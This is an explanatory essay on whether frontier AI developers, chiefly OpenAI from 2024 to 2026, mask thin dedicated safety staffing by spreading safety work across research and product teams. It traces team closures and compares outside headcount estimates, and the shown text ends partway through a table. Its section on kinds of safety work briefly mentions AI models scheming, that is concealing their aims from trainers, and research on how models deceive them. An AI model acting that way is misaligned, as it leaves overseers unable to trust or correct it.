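# Whether embedding safety work in product and research teams hides or excuses thin dedicated safety staffing

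## What dedicated and embedded safety work are

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ people to find out how those models could do harm and to prevent it. Some of these people belong to a dedicated safety team, a named group whose members work only on safety and report to a safety lead. Others do embedded safety work as members of a research or product team and report to its manager. Since 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has closed or split several dedicated teams, saying each time that the work continues in other teams. Such a statement is an integration claim. Critics see these claims as cover for downsizing. Defenders answer that counting only people with "safety" in their job title misses much of the work.

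A dispute from August 2026 shows how hard the question is to settle from outside. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team tested models for abilities that could cause catastrophic harm, such as in biology or hacking, and designed safeguards. Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate owners for biological risk and for cyber, and nobody appears to have lost a job, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The team's head stayed at the company in a narrower role. OpenAI rejected the word "disbanded". A spokesperson told The Next Web that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The news site CTech reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,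 promised "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

Neither account shows whether safety effort at OpenAI has fallen. The people who test for biological risk may still spend the whole week on it, as they did in June, or they may now spend half the week getting the next model out, which would halve the effort. The payroll would look the same in both cases. The Next Web gave arguments for each reading. No single team now has a full view of catastrophic risk, but a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and its assessors may sit far from the engineers who know the models best.

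People had the same argument in 2024, when OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. The company said its research teams would absorb the work. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety and responsibility staff, and had also argued that such work should not be isolated from other teams. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the surest way to get safety work resources and influence over decisions.

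### The kinds of work called safety

"Safety" at a frontier developer covers at least five different jobs, and some can be moved from a dedicated team into product and research teams more successfully than others.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour, and tests for scheming, in which a model conceals its aims from the people who train it. Preparedness work is the testing and safeguarding that the OpenAI dispute concerned. Safety training of products shapes how a released model behaves. Engineers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they also close off jailbreaks (prompts that trick it into answering anyway) and build classifiers, smaller models that screen what goes in and out. A neighbouring group at OpenAI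 works with product teams to build the tools that measure risk and enforce safeguards once a model is in use, according to the company's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering*.

Abuse monitoring starts once customers are using the product. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Sensitive Deployments* describes an Integrity team that turns policies and threat models into product controls, review workflows and enforcement. Policy work defines what counts as harm. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* describes a Model Policy team that sorts harms into categories and sets the criteria for judging whether a model reasons about them well, on subjects from catastrophic risk to teenagers' safety. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* describes a role that tracks safety reviews and tables of risks to make sure this work is done before a launch.

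Where the deadlines come from is a rough guide to which of these jobs a person can do part-time inside a product team. For safety training, abuse monitoring and most policy work, they come from the product. A new feature needs a classifier by its launch date, and a wave of misuse needs a response within the week. These tasks are bounded, they use the product's own data, and the product manager has her own reasons to want them finished, so an engineer can do useful work on them in two days a week.

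Alignment research has few outside deadlines, so work that has them tends to take priority. Shah (2025), *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, lists six goals for the year for the AGI safety team that Rohin Shah leads at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level ability across the board.) One goal was to show that a form of debate between AI systems beats strong alternatives on a realistic task. Shah guessed that the team, whose members mostly choose their own projects, would reach four or five of the six. He also conceded that more pressing business takes priority over AGI safety to at least some degree, even though the company has had a dedicated team since 2016. A researcher who reports to a product manager has less protection from that pressure.

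Preparedness work falls in between. Running an existing test on a new model is a scheduled job that can be done close to the product. Google DeepMind has put some of the related engineering there. It advertised for a Frontier Safety Mitigation team, which builds defences against dangerous capabilities, inside the group responsible for the safety of Gemini, its main model family. Inventing a test for an ability that no model yet has is research, and so is planning a safeguard before anyone needs it, which was another of Shah's goals for 2025.

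The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risk, makes a similar distinction in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies. In its survey, the institute asks companies to separate "immediate product safety" from "forward-looking/fundamental research". The distinction matters because a developer that loses ten alignment researchers and hires ten classifier engineers can truthfully report that its safety staff has not shrunk.

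It is also unclear which teams belong in the total. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that OpenAI closed its mission alignment team early in 2026 and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) treated the team as Superalignment's successor. But OpenAI called it "a support function" that helped staff and the public understand the company's mission, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. By that description, the closure took little away from technical safety research, and a critic who lists the team beside Superalignment is counting two rather different kinds of team.

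### Three arrangements

Online platforms faced the same choice before AI developers did, in the field they call trust and safety, which protects users from abuse. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* contrasts a centralised model, in which one team owns the work from end to end, with a dispersed model, in which specialists report to the heads of separate business units. It also mentions hybrids. Carried over to frontier developers, that gives three arrangements:

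- A dedicated team. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team researches new techniques and works with the rest of the company to apply them, in the words of Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment*.
- Embedded staff. OpenAI moved the members of its mission alignment team into other teams, where, it said, they do similar work.
- A central team with specialists posted to other teams. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* (2026) places that job in the Safety Systems department, while a posting by OpenAI for this kind of policy work describes the role as "embedded in our research teams", with a direct influence on how models train.

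As the last example shows, readers can learn very little from a company's description of its safety staff as "embedded". A policy specialist can spend every day among researchers and still answer to a safety manager who sets her priorities and decides on her promotion. She is in a very different position from someone whose reporting line, the chain of managers with those powers, runs through the research team. The Trust & Safety Professional Association warns that staff who report to a business unit have an incentive to go along with leaders who care only about growth. It also warns that under the central model, the rest of the company may come to see the safety team as a cost and an obstacle and leave it out of conversations about new products. Posting specialists from a central team to other teams is an attempt to give them daily contact with those teams while keeping them under the central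 team's management.

In the Preparedness dispute, OpenAI says the leaders for cyber and biology report to a head of safety. If so, the result is closer to a central team with new internal divisions than to embedded work in the strict sense. If those leaders' staff answer to managers in the research teams where they sit, it is embedding, but the public statements cover only the leaders. OpenAI had already placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese in July 2026, with the new title of VP of Research and Safety, The Next Web reported. A company can therefore have a safety lead who reports to an executive also responsible for research.

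### Hiding and excusing

Critics of integration claims usually charge that embedding both hides and excuses thin staffing, but the two charges need different evidence.

Embedding hides thin safety staffing when staff spend little time on safety and outsiders can't tell. Suppose a developer breaks up a safety team of twenty and moves its members into research teams. If all twenty still work on safety full time, the effort remains twenty full-time equivalents (one FTE is one person's full working time). If each spends only one day a week on safety, the effort falls to four. In both cases, a list of team names shows no safety staff and a count of everyone who does any safety work shows twenty, so neither measure reveals the drop.

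Embedding is only part of the reason safety staffing is unclear. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for the number of full-time-equivalent technical staff on their safety research teams, with each person counted once under their primary team. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no figures, even though dedicated teams are easier to count than embedded work. OpenAI and Anthropic had also left the figures out of the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Even if the companies had answered in full, the counting rule would have missed anyone who works on safety one day a week but whose primary team is a product team.

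Counting only dedicated staff can also miss real investment. In a footnote, Shah compared Google's spending on technical AGI safety with that of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and was unsure which had spent more. He counted only the running costs of the team whose members are motivated by AGI safety. He left out other Google teams whose research he thought was clearly relevant, such as work on robustness or on better ways to train models from human feedback. Shah was recruiting at the time and had reason to make the company look serious, but leaving out those teams lowered his estimate. An outsider who counted only the members of his team would leave out the same work.

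A company excuses thin staffing when it has few safety specialists and gives a bad argument that few are enough because other teams also do safety work. It can do this openly. A developer could publish an exact count of five specialists and argue that its thousand engineers all look after safety. Publishing the count would answer the charge of hiding, but outsiders could still find the argument weak. A developer can also hide its staffing without excusing it, if it spreads its safety staff across teams for sound engineering reasons, publishes no count and never claims that it needs fewer of them.

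Whether embedding safety work is justified depends largely on the kind of work. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in July 2026 that integration would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to The Next Web. That is a plausible reason to seat classifier engineers and evaluators beside the people who train the model. It does little to show whether a company can do with fewer people on long-range alignment research, which gains less from being near a launch. A company that applies the argument to work it doesn't fit is using it as an excuse.

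The evidence so far from the Preparedness case better supports the charge that embedding hides thin dedicated staffing than the charge that it excuses it. OpenAI named the executive in charge only after press reports, and its statement gave neither staff numbers nor hours. In his quoted remarks, Brockman said that safeguards would improve but did not claim that fewer specialists would be enough. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", so any defence of xAI has to rest on work done elsewhere in the company.

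### What a judge of an integration claim has to ask

Whether a claim holds up depends on the answers to six questions. They are best answered in this order, because it is hard to say how much time people spend on safety before knowing who they are.

1. What moved? A company can move tasks, people or managers, or only retire a name, and the announcement may come long after the event. In April 2025, more than a year before the reported closure, an OpenAI spokesperson already described preparedness work as distributed across multiple teams, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.
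2. How many people do safety work now, wherever they sit? OpenAI did not disclose the new assignments of the mission alignment staff, as Data Phoenix noted, so even a group of seven is hard to follow.
3. How much of their time does it get? This separates the twenty FTEs from the four.
4. Does the work improve? Chen's claim is open to test: if he is right, safety findings should change models and launch plans sooner than they did under the old structure.
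5. Who can delay or stop a release? Early in August 2026, just after the reported split, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold that the company itself calls critical. Somebody there still had stop authority, the recognised power to delay or block a model. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI has not said who used it.
6. What resources remain? Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, complained on leaving that OpenAI had put too little computing power into the problem, as Axios reported. Shah wrote that none of his team's projects at Google DeepMind were short of computing power and that the scarce thing was people. A reorganisation that keeps every researcher can still starve the work at one company, and one that protects the computing budget can do so at another.

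## Establishing what OpenAI moved, and where

Most of the teams in this dispute date from 2023. After Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down that July, the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups* (2023). The groups were Superalignment, Preparedness, and Safety Systems, which handled the safe release of models. By August 2026, OpenAI had closed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and was denying a report that it had also closed Preparedness.

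When a team closes, its people, tasks and managers can go to different places. Press reports mostly cover the managers, who tend to announce their own moves on social media. The tasks are harder to trace, but a claim that the team's work was integrated into other teams is mainly about them.

### Superalignment, May 2024

OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023 under co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and pledged it a fifth of the company's computing power. Both men left in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then said that it was moving the team's work into its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago", as Axios reported. By that account, the company began dispersing the team before its leaders left. In Gizmodo's timeline of OpenAI's departing safety leaders, the team dissolved when Leike left. OpenAI therefore either chose to break up a working team or reassigned the members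 of one that had just lost its leaders.

Reports also differ on what the research teams took in. Axios wrote that they absorbed the team's work, while TRENDS MENA, a news site, reported that OpenAI was integrating the team's members into "other projects and research". Researchers who join another project don't necessarily bring their old work with them, so OpenAI could have moved every member to a research team and still ended most of the team's work.

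John Schulman, another founder, took over Leike's duties, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken 'a backseat to shiny products'*. He held them for about three months before leaving that August for Anthropic, a rival developer. The other members are harder to trace because Axios did not say how many people moved or which teams received them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, a rough upper limit on the team's size, and that about 16 were left by August.

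Most of the criticism in Leike's resignation statement, including the complaint about computing power, concerns the time when his team was intact rather than its closure. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*, reported his post of 17 May, in which he wrote that safety at OpenAI had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products" and called on the company to become "safety-first". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. The statement is strong evidence about OpenAI's priorities, from someone who had seen them at close range. It is also evidence that a dedicated team with well-known leaders and a public pledge behind it can still lack resources.

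### AGI Readiness, October 2024

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving and that his team would close. The team worked on policies to help the company and the wider world prepare for AGI. *End of an Era*, an article in the AI industry newsletter Obsolete, reprinted his message to colleagues, which gives more detail about where staff and projects would go than OpenAI has given for any other closure. The economic research group, until recently part of the team, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, and the remaining members would join other teams. Brundage was also arranging to transfer some projects to a Mission Alignment team that Joshua Achiam, a long-serving safety researcher, was building.

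Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, noted that Brundage didn't say how OpenAI was redeploying the staff outside the economics group. In its comment to Meyer, OpenAI praised Brundage's plans for independent research but made no promise about the team's work, so it closed the team while saying little about integrating that work elsewhere.

The known destinations don't fit the usual meaning of embedding either. A chief economist's group neither trains models nor builds products. Meyer added that Brundage had earlier lost some of his research on near-term policy to Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, executives who dealt with governments and public affairs. Economists can keep studying how AI affects jobs, and a policy department can keep drafting positions on regulation, but neither has much reason to ask whether OpenAI itself is ready for what it is building,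 which was the question the team was named for. Brundage wrote in the essay he published on leaving that no frontier developer was ready.

Rosie Campbell described the closure from lower down. She had worked with Brundage on policy for advanced AI, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and she testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California, she learned at the end of 2024 that the team would close. Its members could look for other jobs inside OpenAI. She saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, and left. (The site has her hearing at the same time that Superalignment would close, though OpenAI had confirmed that in May.)

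Brundage wrote that OpenAI would distribute his staff among other teams, which suggests that each person had a place waiting, but Campbell testified that people had to find one. If she is right, the team's work survived only where another manager already wanted it, and employees with unusual specialisms were the most likely to leave. She was testifying in a hostile lawsuit, about a year and a half after the event. But Brundage's message doesn't contradict her account, and he left OpenAI on friendly terms. He told colleagues that the company's work mattered, though he gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

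### Preparedness, July 2024 to February 2026

OpenAI has spread out the work of its Preparedness team, put it under a new head, and then divided it again. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team in 2023. In July 2024 the company moved him to a different role in its research organisation, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. His new role focused on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person at OpenAI in a safety role with any real power.

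Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over as head, and Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day. Candela gave up the post in the spring of 2025, and again OpenAI made no announcement. He wrote on LinkedIn in April that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" on a team working on healthcare applications, because he wanted to get back to building things. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela would probably stay involved in preparedness in some capacity.

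The spokesperson also said that, under a new structure, several teams shared the preparedness work, dealing with matters such as capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations, while an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group had taken over governance. It is unclear how much of this was new in April. Obsolete learned of the restructuring by asking about Candela. Shortly after the newsletter got in touch, OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it tracks catastrophic risks.

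Candela later moved again, to lead recruiting, which left preparedness without a permanent head, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus equity. Altman warned applicants that it would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from an AGI safety job at Anthropic to fill the role, according to *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic*.

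The post had been empty for about ten months. A critic could read the advertisement as an admission that work spread over several teams needs someone in charge of it all. OpenAI could answer that it had a vacancy and took its time filling it. Either way, the team outlasted the announcement that others were sharing its work. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, testified in the Musk case in May 2026. He listed a preparedness team among the company's safety groups, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. So when OpenAI says that it has distributed some work, the team that used to do it may still exist, though much of its work may have moved elsewhere.

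### Mission Alignment, February 2026

Altman announced Achiam's new team on 25 September 2024, the same day that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said she was leaving. Platformer reported the team's closure in February 2026 and counted seven employees. OpenAI confirmed the closure to TechCrunch (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*), and a spokesperson said the team's six or seven people were now in "different parts of the company". The two counts may differ only over whether to include Achiam. Achiam became "chief futurist", to study how the world will change in response to AI, and worked with one colleague, the physicist Jason Pruet. OpenAI named no successor for the team's work.

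The Next Web treated Mission Alignment as the successor to Superalignment, and Gizmodo wrote more cautiously that it "seems to have been" the successor. If so, OpenAI has abolished its main alignment team twice, which makes its record look worse. The claim has some support, because Ropek quoted OpenAI's own description of a team that worked to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds like technical research.

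But that description may belong to another group. TechCrunch called Achiam the former head of OpenAI's "Alignment team", and Kolter testified three months after the closure that OpenAI had an alignment team. He said it helps to train models in ways that "align with human values", which is almost the same wording. In July 2026 the company also had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese. TechCrunch seems to have confused two teams with similar names.

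The evidence that Mission Alignment succeeded Superalignment is also weak. When Superalignment closed, its work went to research teams and Leike's duties went to Schulman. Mission Alignment was created four months later, and Platformer described its purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The only documented transfer to Mission Alignment is the set of projects that Brundage was handing over from AGI Readiness, so it was at most a partial successor to that team.

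The correction helps OpenAI because alignment research evidently continued somewhere in the company after February 2026, in a team of unknown size. But it also means that any projects Achiam's team took over from AGI Readiness were left without a team for the second time in sixteen months, and OpenAI has not said where they went. Anyone checking the claim that Brundage's work continues would have to trace what happened to those projects after Achiam's team lost them.

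### Safety under research management, July 2026

In the second week of July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reported the news in Wired, along with a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Glaese, already a vice president of research and head of alignment, became VP of research and safety, and the company's safety teams would now report to her. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent replacement.

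The quoted parts of Chen's memo to staff describe a management problem. OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", he wrote, and the time between releases had fallen greatly, so coordination around safety was a bigger problem than ever. His better-known claim, that safety would have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions, comes from a statement he gave to Wired, according to Zeff, who saw the memo, although The Next Web attributed it to the memo.

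Poor coordination is a good reason to put research and safety under one manager, but it doesn't justify having fewer safety staff, and Chen didn't claim it did. If the demands on safety "continue to increase", as he wrote, a reader would expect more safety staff, but neither the statement nor the quoted passages of the memo indicate whether OpenAI planned to hire them.

Zeff reported that the management of OpenAI's safety teams changed in July, but reported no transfer of the people in them, so an outsider could count very little movement. The merger was at the top. A safety researcher could have kept the same desk, colleagues, project and immediate manager while the top of her reporting line passed to an executive who was already a vice president of research. Critics quoted by The Next Web objected to this change because, they said, a safety team inside research has less power to delay a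 product. OpenAI argues that safety staff will hear about plans earlier.

Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left. Zeff reported that Heidecke left after the reorganisation, but not that it caused his departure. Gizmodo joked about the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders but conceded that there was no direct evidence that the company was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster. Achiam resigned the same week, after nine years. Sandhini Agarwal, whom a spokesperson had described in 2025 as leading all of the governance work on safety, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. OpenAI thus lost three people who could have explained the old structure to outsiders, just as it was changing to a new one.

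### The dispute over Preparedness, August 2026

The Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July came five weeks after Chen's memo. OpenAI's denial does not contradict most of the report. Both sides accept that senior people now lead the work, divided by subject. The Next Web added a correction to its own story after the denial but still wrote that this arrangement "is not in dispute". Nobody has challenged OpenAI's statement that the leaders for each subject report to Jain. Both sides also describe Scandinaro giving up the post of head of preparedness.

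Scandinaro now works on what follows if AI systems begin to improve themselves, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team*. In its denial, OpenAI named three fields that have their own research leaders: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Scandinaro probably leads the self-improvement work, though OpenAI hasn't said so. If he does, he went from overseeing all the catastrophic risks in June to overseeing one in August, while colleagues took the others. The layer OpenAI removed was the single head of preparedness, a post it had advertised eight months earlier.

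Whether this amounts to disbanding depends largely on what "team" means. A group that loses its shared leader and has its subjects divided up is no longer one team in the ordinary sense, so the Financial Times had grounds to call this disbanding. OpenAI can reply that the same people work on the same risks and that all their leaders report to one person. The choice of word doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the work has an owner, because both accounts give the same answer.

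It is unclear whether the team's ordinary members still form a single group or now belong to separate teams under the subject leaders. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) ended with an apology for inaccurate information and said that, as Engadget understood it, the only change to the team was Scandinaro's departure as head. That would mean the members are still together. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had defended a larger change. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he promised that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration" between safety and model development. OpenAI would hardly need to promise that if it had only replaced one manager. It could settle this by saying who manages the biologists and the security researchers from week to week.

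Some of the criticism in August was weaker than it looked. Engadget's original story reported staff cuts, which the other reports don't support. Leike told the Financial Times that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products, repeating his charge of 2024. He had left for Anthropic two years earlier, so he could speak with authority only about the period before then. Counts of closed teams are also unreliable. The Next Web called Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI had dismantled, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, but a month earlier it had listed Mission Alignment as the third. A careful count for 2024 to 2026 is three teams closed, one closure in dispute, and one merger of management.

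It is also unclear whether Jain is the permanent head of safety. In July her title was interim head of safety systems. In its August denial OpenAI called her "our head of safety", which could mean that her appointment had become permanent or only that a spokesperson had shortened her title. Her position matters more than it did in July because the subject leaders now report to her. The structure below her may also still be changing. According to Axios, Wired at about the same time described the teams that oversee alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models as being in the middle of a messy reorganisation.

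On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure environment on site, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and the publication of results. "Embedded" has a different meaning here, because the assessors belong to other organisations. They add nothing to OpenAI's own safety staff and replace none of the people it moved. They may still become useful sources of evidence, because an assessor who talks to employees on site can learn who does the safety work now, which no outsider could find out in August.

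### Research teams or product teams

The record of the closures gives little support to critics who often describe OpenAI as scattering its safety staff among the people who build products. Superalignment's work went to research teams. The preparedness work of 2025 went to teams working on capabilities, evaluations and mitigations, all of which are close to model development. In July 2026 the safety teams came under a research executive, and in August OpenAI described the people in charge of each catastrophic risk as "research leaders". Mądry also moved to a research post.

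Candela made the clearest move into a product team when he went to build healthcare applications. That makes him a safety manager who left safety work, unless he was also involved in preparedness, which the spokesperson thought probable. The other evidence is poor. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, wrote that OpenAI had moved the Mission Alignment staff to "research and product lines" and credited this to TechCrunch, but TechCrunch had reported only that they went to different parts of the company. The Next Web wrote in August that people in the teams shipping the product now made decisions on critical risks, but that was its own comment on a report that referred to existing teams.

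Even so, some safety staff may have moved to product teams. OpenAI has never said where it put the remaining members of AGI Readiness or the staff of Mission Alignment, and any of them could now be working on ChatGPT. The number is probably small, since Mission Alignment had six or seven people and AGI Readiness was one team in a company that had only about 1,700 employees when the team closed.

In principle, a research team protects long-term safety work from launch dates better than a product team does. That difference has been shrinking at OpenAI, judging by Chen's own account of how fast the company now trains and releases models. A researcher who studies how models deceive their trainers may find that her research colleagues are as busy with the next model as a product team would be.

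OpenAI's claims have also grown stronger over time. The company said in 2024 that research teams would take in Superalignment's work, in 2025 that several teams shared preparedness, and in February 2026 that the Mission Alignment staff were doing similar work elsewhere. All three are claims that the work continues. In the summer of 2026, Chen and Brockman went further and promised that integration would make safety work better. That promise needs more proof than the earlier claims, because showing that nobody lost a job would not be enough.

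Kolter gave the most modest account in court. Asked about Superalignment and AGI Readiness, he testified that other teams were doing some of that research. "Some" could mean nearly all of it or very little, and it allows for a possibility the press statements leave out, that part of the work stopped when the teams closed. Kolter had good reason to present OpenAI well, and as chair of the board's safety committee he was in a position to know, so his answer is probably the safest summary of what happened to the two teams' research.

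The table gives the record for each change. A dash means that OpenAI and the press reports give no figure or name.

| Team and date | Size | Destination | Named successor | Known departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, May 2024 | – | Research teams | John Schulman, until August 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike |
| AGI Readiness, October 2024 | – | Economics group to the chief economist; some projects to Mission Alignment; other staff to unnamed teams | Ronnie Chatterji, for economics only | Miles Brundage, Rosie Campbell |
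| Preparedness, April 2025 (work spread out, team kept) | – | Teams for capabilities, evaluations and mitigations | Dylan Scandinaro, from February 2026 | None; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela changed jobs inside OpenAI |
| Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Six or seven | Unnamed teams | – | Joshua Achiam, July 2026 |
| All safety teams, July 2026 (merger of management) | About 200, by Kolter's count in May | Under Mia Glaese, VP of research and safety | Saachi Jain, as interim head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke; Sandhini Agarwal left the same month |
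| Preparedness, end of July 2026 (closure disputed) | – | Separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | Saachi Jain, to whom the leaders report | None; Scandinaro took a narrower job |

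## How outsiders count safety staff

Of the teams that OpenAI closed between 2024 and 2026, Mission Alignment is the only one whose size the company gave. Outsiders who want to know how many people work on safety there mostly have to estimate. Their result is a safety headcount, the number of people an observer classes as safety staff, and they often turn it into a share of the workforce. The work takes four steps:

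1. Choose a definition. The observer decides which jobs count (alignment research alone, or also safety training, abuse monitoring and policy) and whether a person has to do them full time.
2. Find the people who fit. Usual sources are team pages, LinkedIn profiles, the names on research papers, press reports of team sizes and the memories of former employees.
3. Choose a denominator. It can be everyone on the payroll, or only the technical staff, which leaves out sales and administration and so gives a higher percentage.
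4. Divide the first number by the second.

Embedding distorts the first two steps. An observer who searches LinkedIn for "safety" will find a member of a dedicated safety team. After a reorganisation, her profile may say only "research engineer", and the search will miss her even if her work hasn't changed. The search can also count someone who keeps "safety" in a job title but spends most of the week on a product launch.

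Some observers avoid the problem by counting something other than people, such as publications or job adverts. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, for example, counts publications. But most of the public argument is about the number of staff.

### Olson's 3.4%

The best-known comparison is Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published on 18 March 2026. She wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Most of the column is behind a paywall, so her numbers circulate second-hand. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary on a website that rates AI news, gives her count as roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees in total, which makes the share 3.4%.

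It is unclear which jobs the 373 people do. Mentat complains that the column doesn't define "safety", which could cover alignment research, policy, trust and safety, or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Olson may have given a definition that Mentat didn't see, because Mentat describes the figures as paywalled. She called the count "a rough estimate".

The split between the companies is also uncertain. Mentat contrasts roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI with two or three at xAI, but does not make clear whether both figures are Olson's. If they are, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 between them. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, according to Intelligibberish's anonymous blog post *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), so 4.4% of its staff would have worked on safety, compared with 2.7% at the other three companies combined.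 That would make the column awkward to cite against OpenAI in particular, even though OpenAI has publicly closed the most safety teams.

The total of 373 is also too exact, since one of its parts is "roughly 200". The broader finding that safety staff are a small minority is more reliable. If Olson missed half of the people who met her definition, the true number would be about 750, or 6.8% of the workforce of 11,000. For the share to reach a tenth, she would have had to miss about two people for each one she found. Critics can therefore fairly say that few people at these companies work on safety full time, but they can't use the figure to show that little safety work gets done, because someone who spends three days a week on it counts as zero.

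Olson made a second comparison that is easy to confuse with the 3.4%. She wrote that investment in safety roles looked "like a rounding error" beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful. This ratio of spending can be far smaller than the ratio of staff because developers spend so much on computing. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's multi-year commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Even if a third of Anthropic's staff worked on safety, their pay would look like a rounding error beside those commitments.

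### Sixteen people or two hundred

Daniel Kokotajlo's count of OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. The plainest reading of his interview in Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) is that 16 people remained from an earlier group. The count would then leave out anyone OpenAI had since hired for the same work. It measures departures better than total staffing, so it does not necessarily contradict the figure of 200.

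Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, so he was counting people he knew. By August he had been gone for four months and relied at least partly on friends still there. He was also an open critic who had called the race to build AGI "reckless". But his claim is easier to check than most because Goldman named eight people who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. Those departures account for more than half of the reported fall.

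An insider can also keep track of people through a reorganisation. Kokotajlo said that some of the remaining staff had moved to other teams after Superalignment closed and could work on similar projects there. He seems to have counted them among the 16. An outsider working from team pages would probably have missed them.

The figure of about 200 comes from Zico Kolter's testimony in May 2026 and covers everyone who works on safety at the company, including the preparedness and alignment teams.

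Growth could explain some of the gap between 16 and 200. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in the autumn of 2024 and about 4,500 in March 2026. If the AGI safety group had grown at the same rate, it would have gone from 16 people to 42, leaving nearly 160 unexplained. Unless OpenAI expanded its long-term safety research much faster than the rest of the company, most of the difference must come from how safety staff are defined. Kokotajlo counted people who worked on the risks of future systems, while Goldman noted that OpenAI had others who worked on the safety of its current models, and Kolter's total could include both groups.

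The table sets out the counts of OpenAI's staff. The two from 2025 come from a survey of the whole AI safety field.

| Who counts as safety staff | Date | Number | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working on AGI safety | Before the departures of 2024 | About 30 | A former employee |
| Members of that group still at OpenAI | August 2024 | About 16 | The same former employee |
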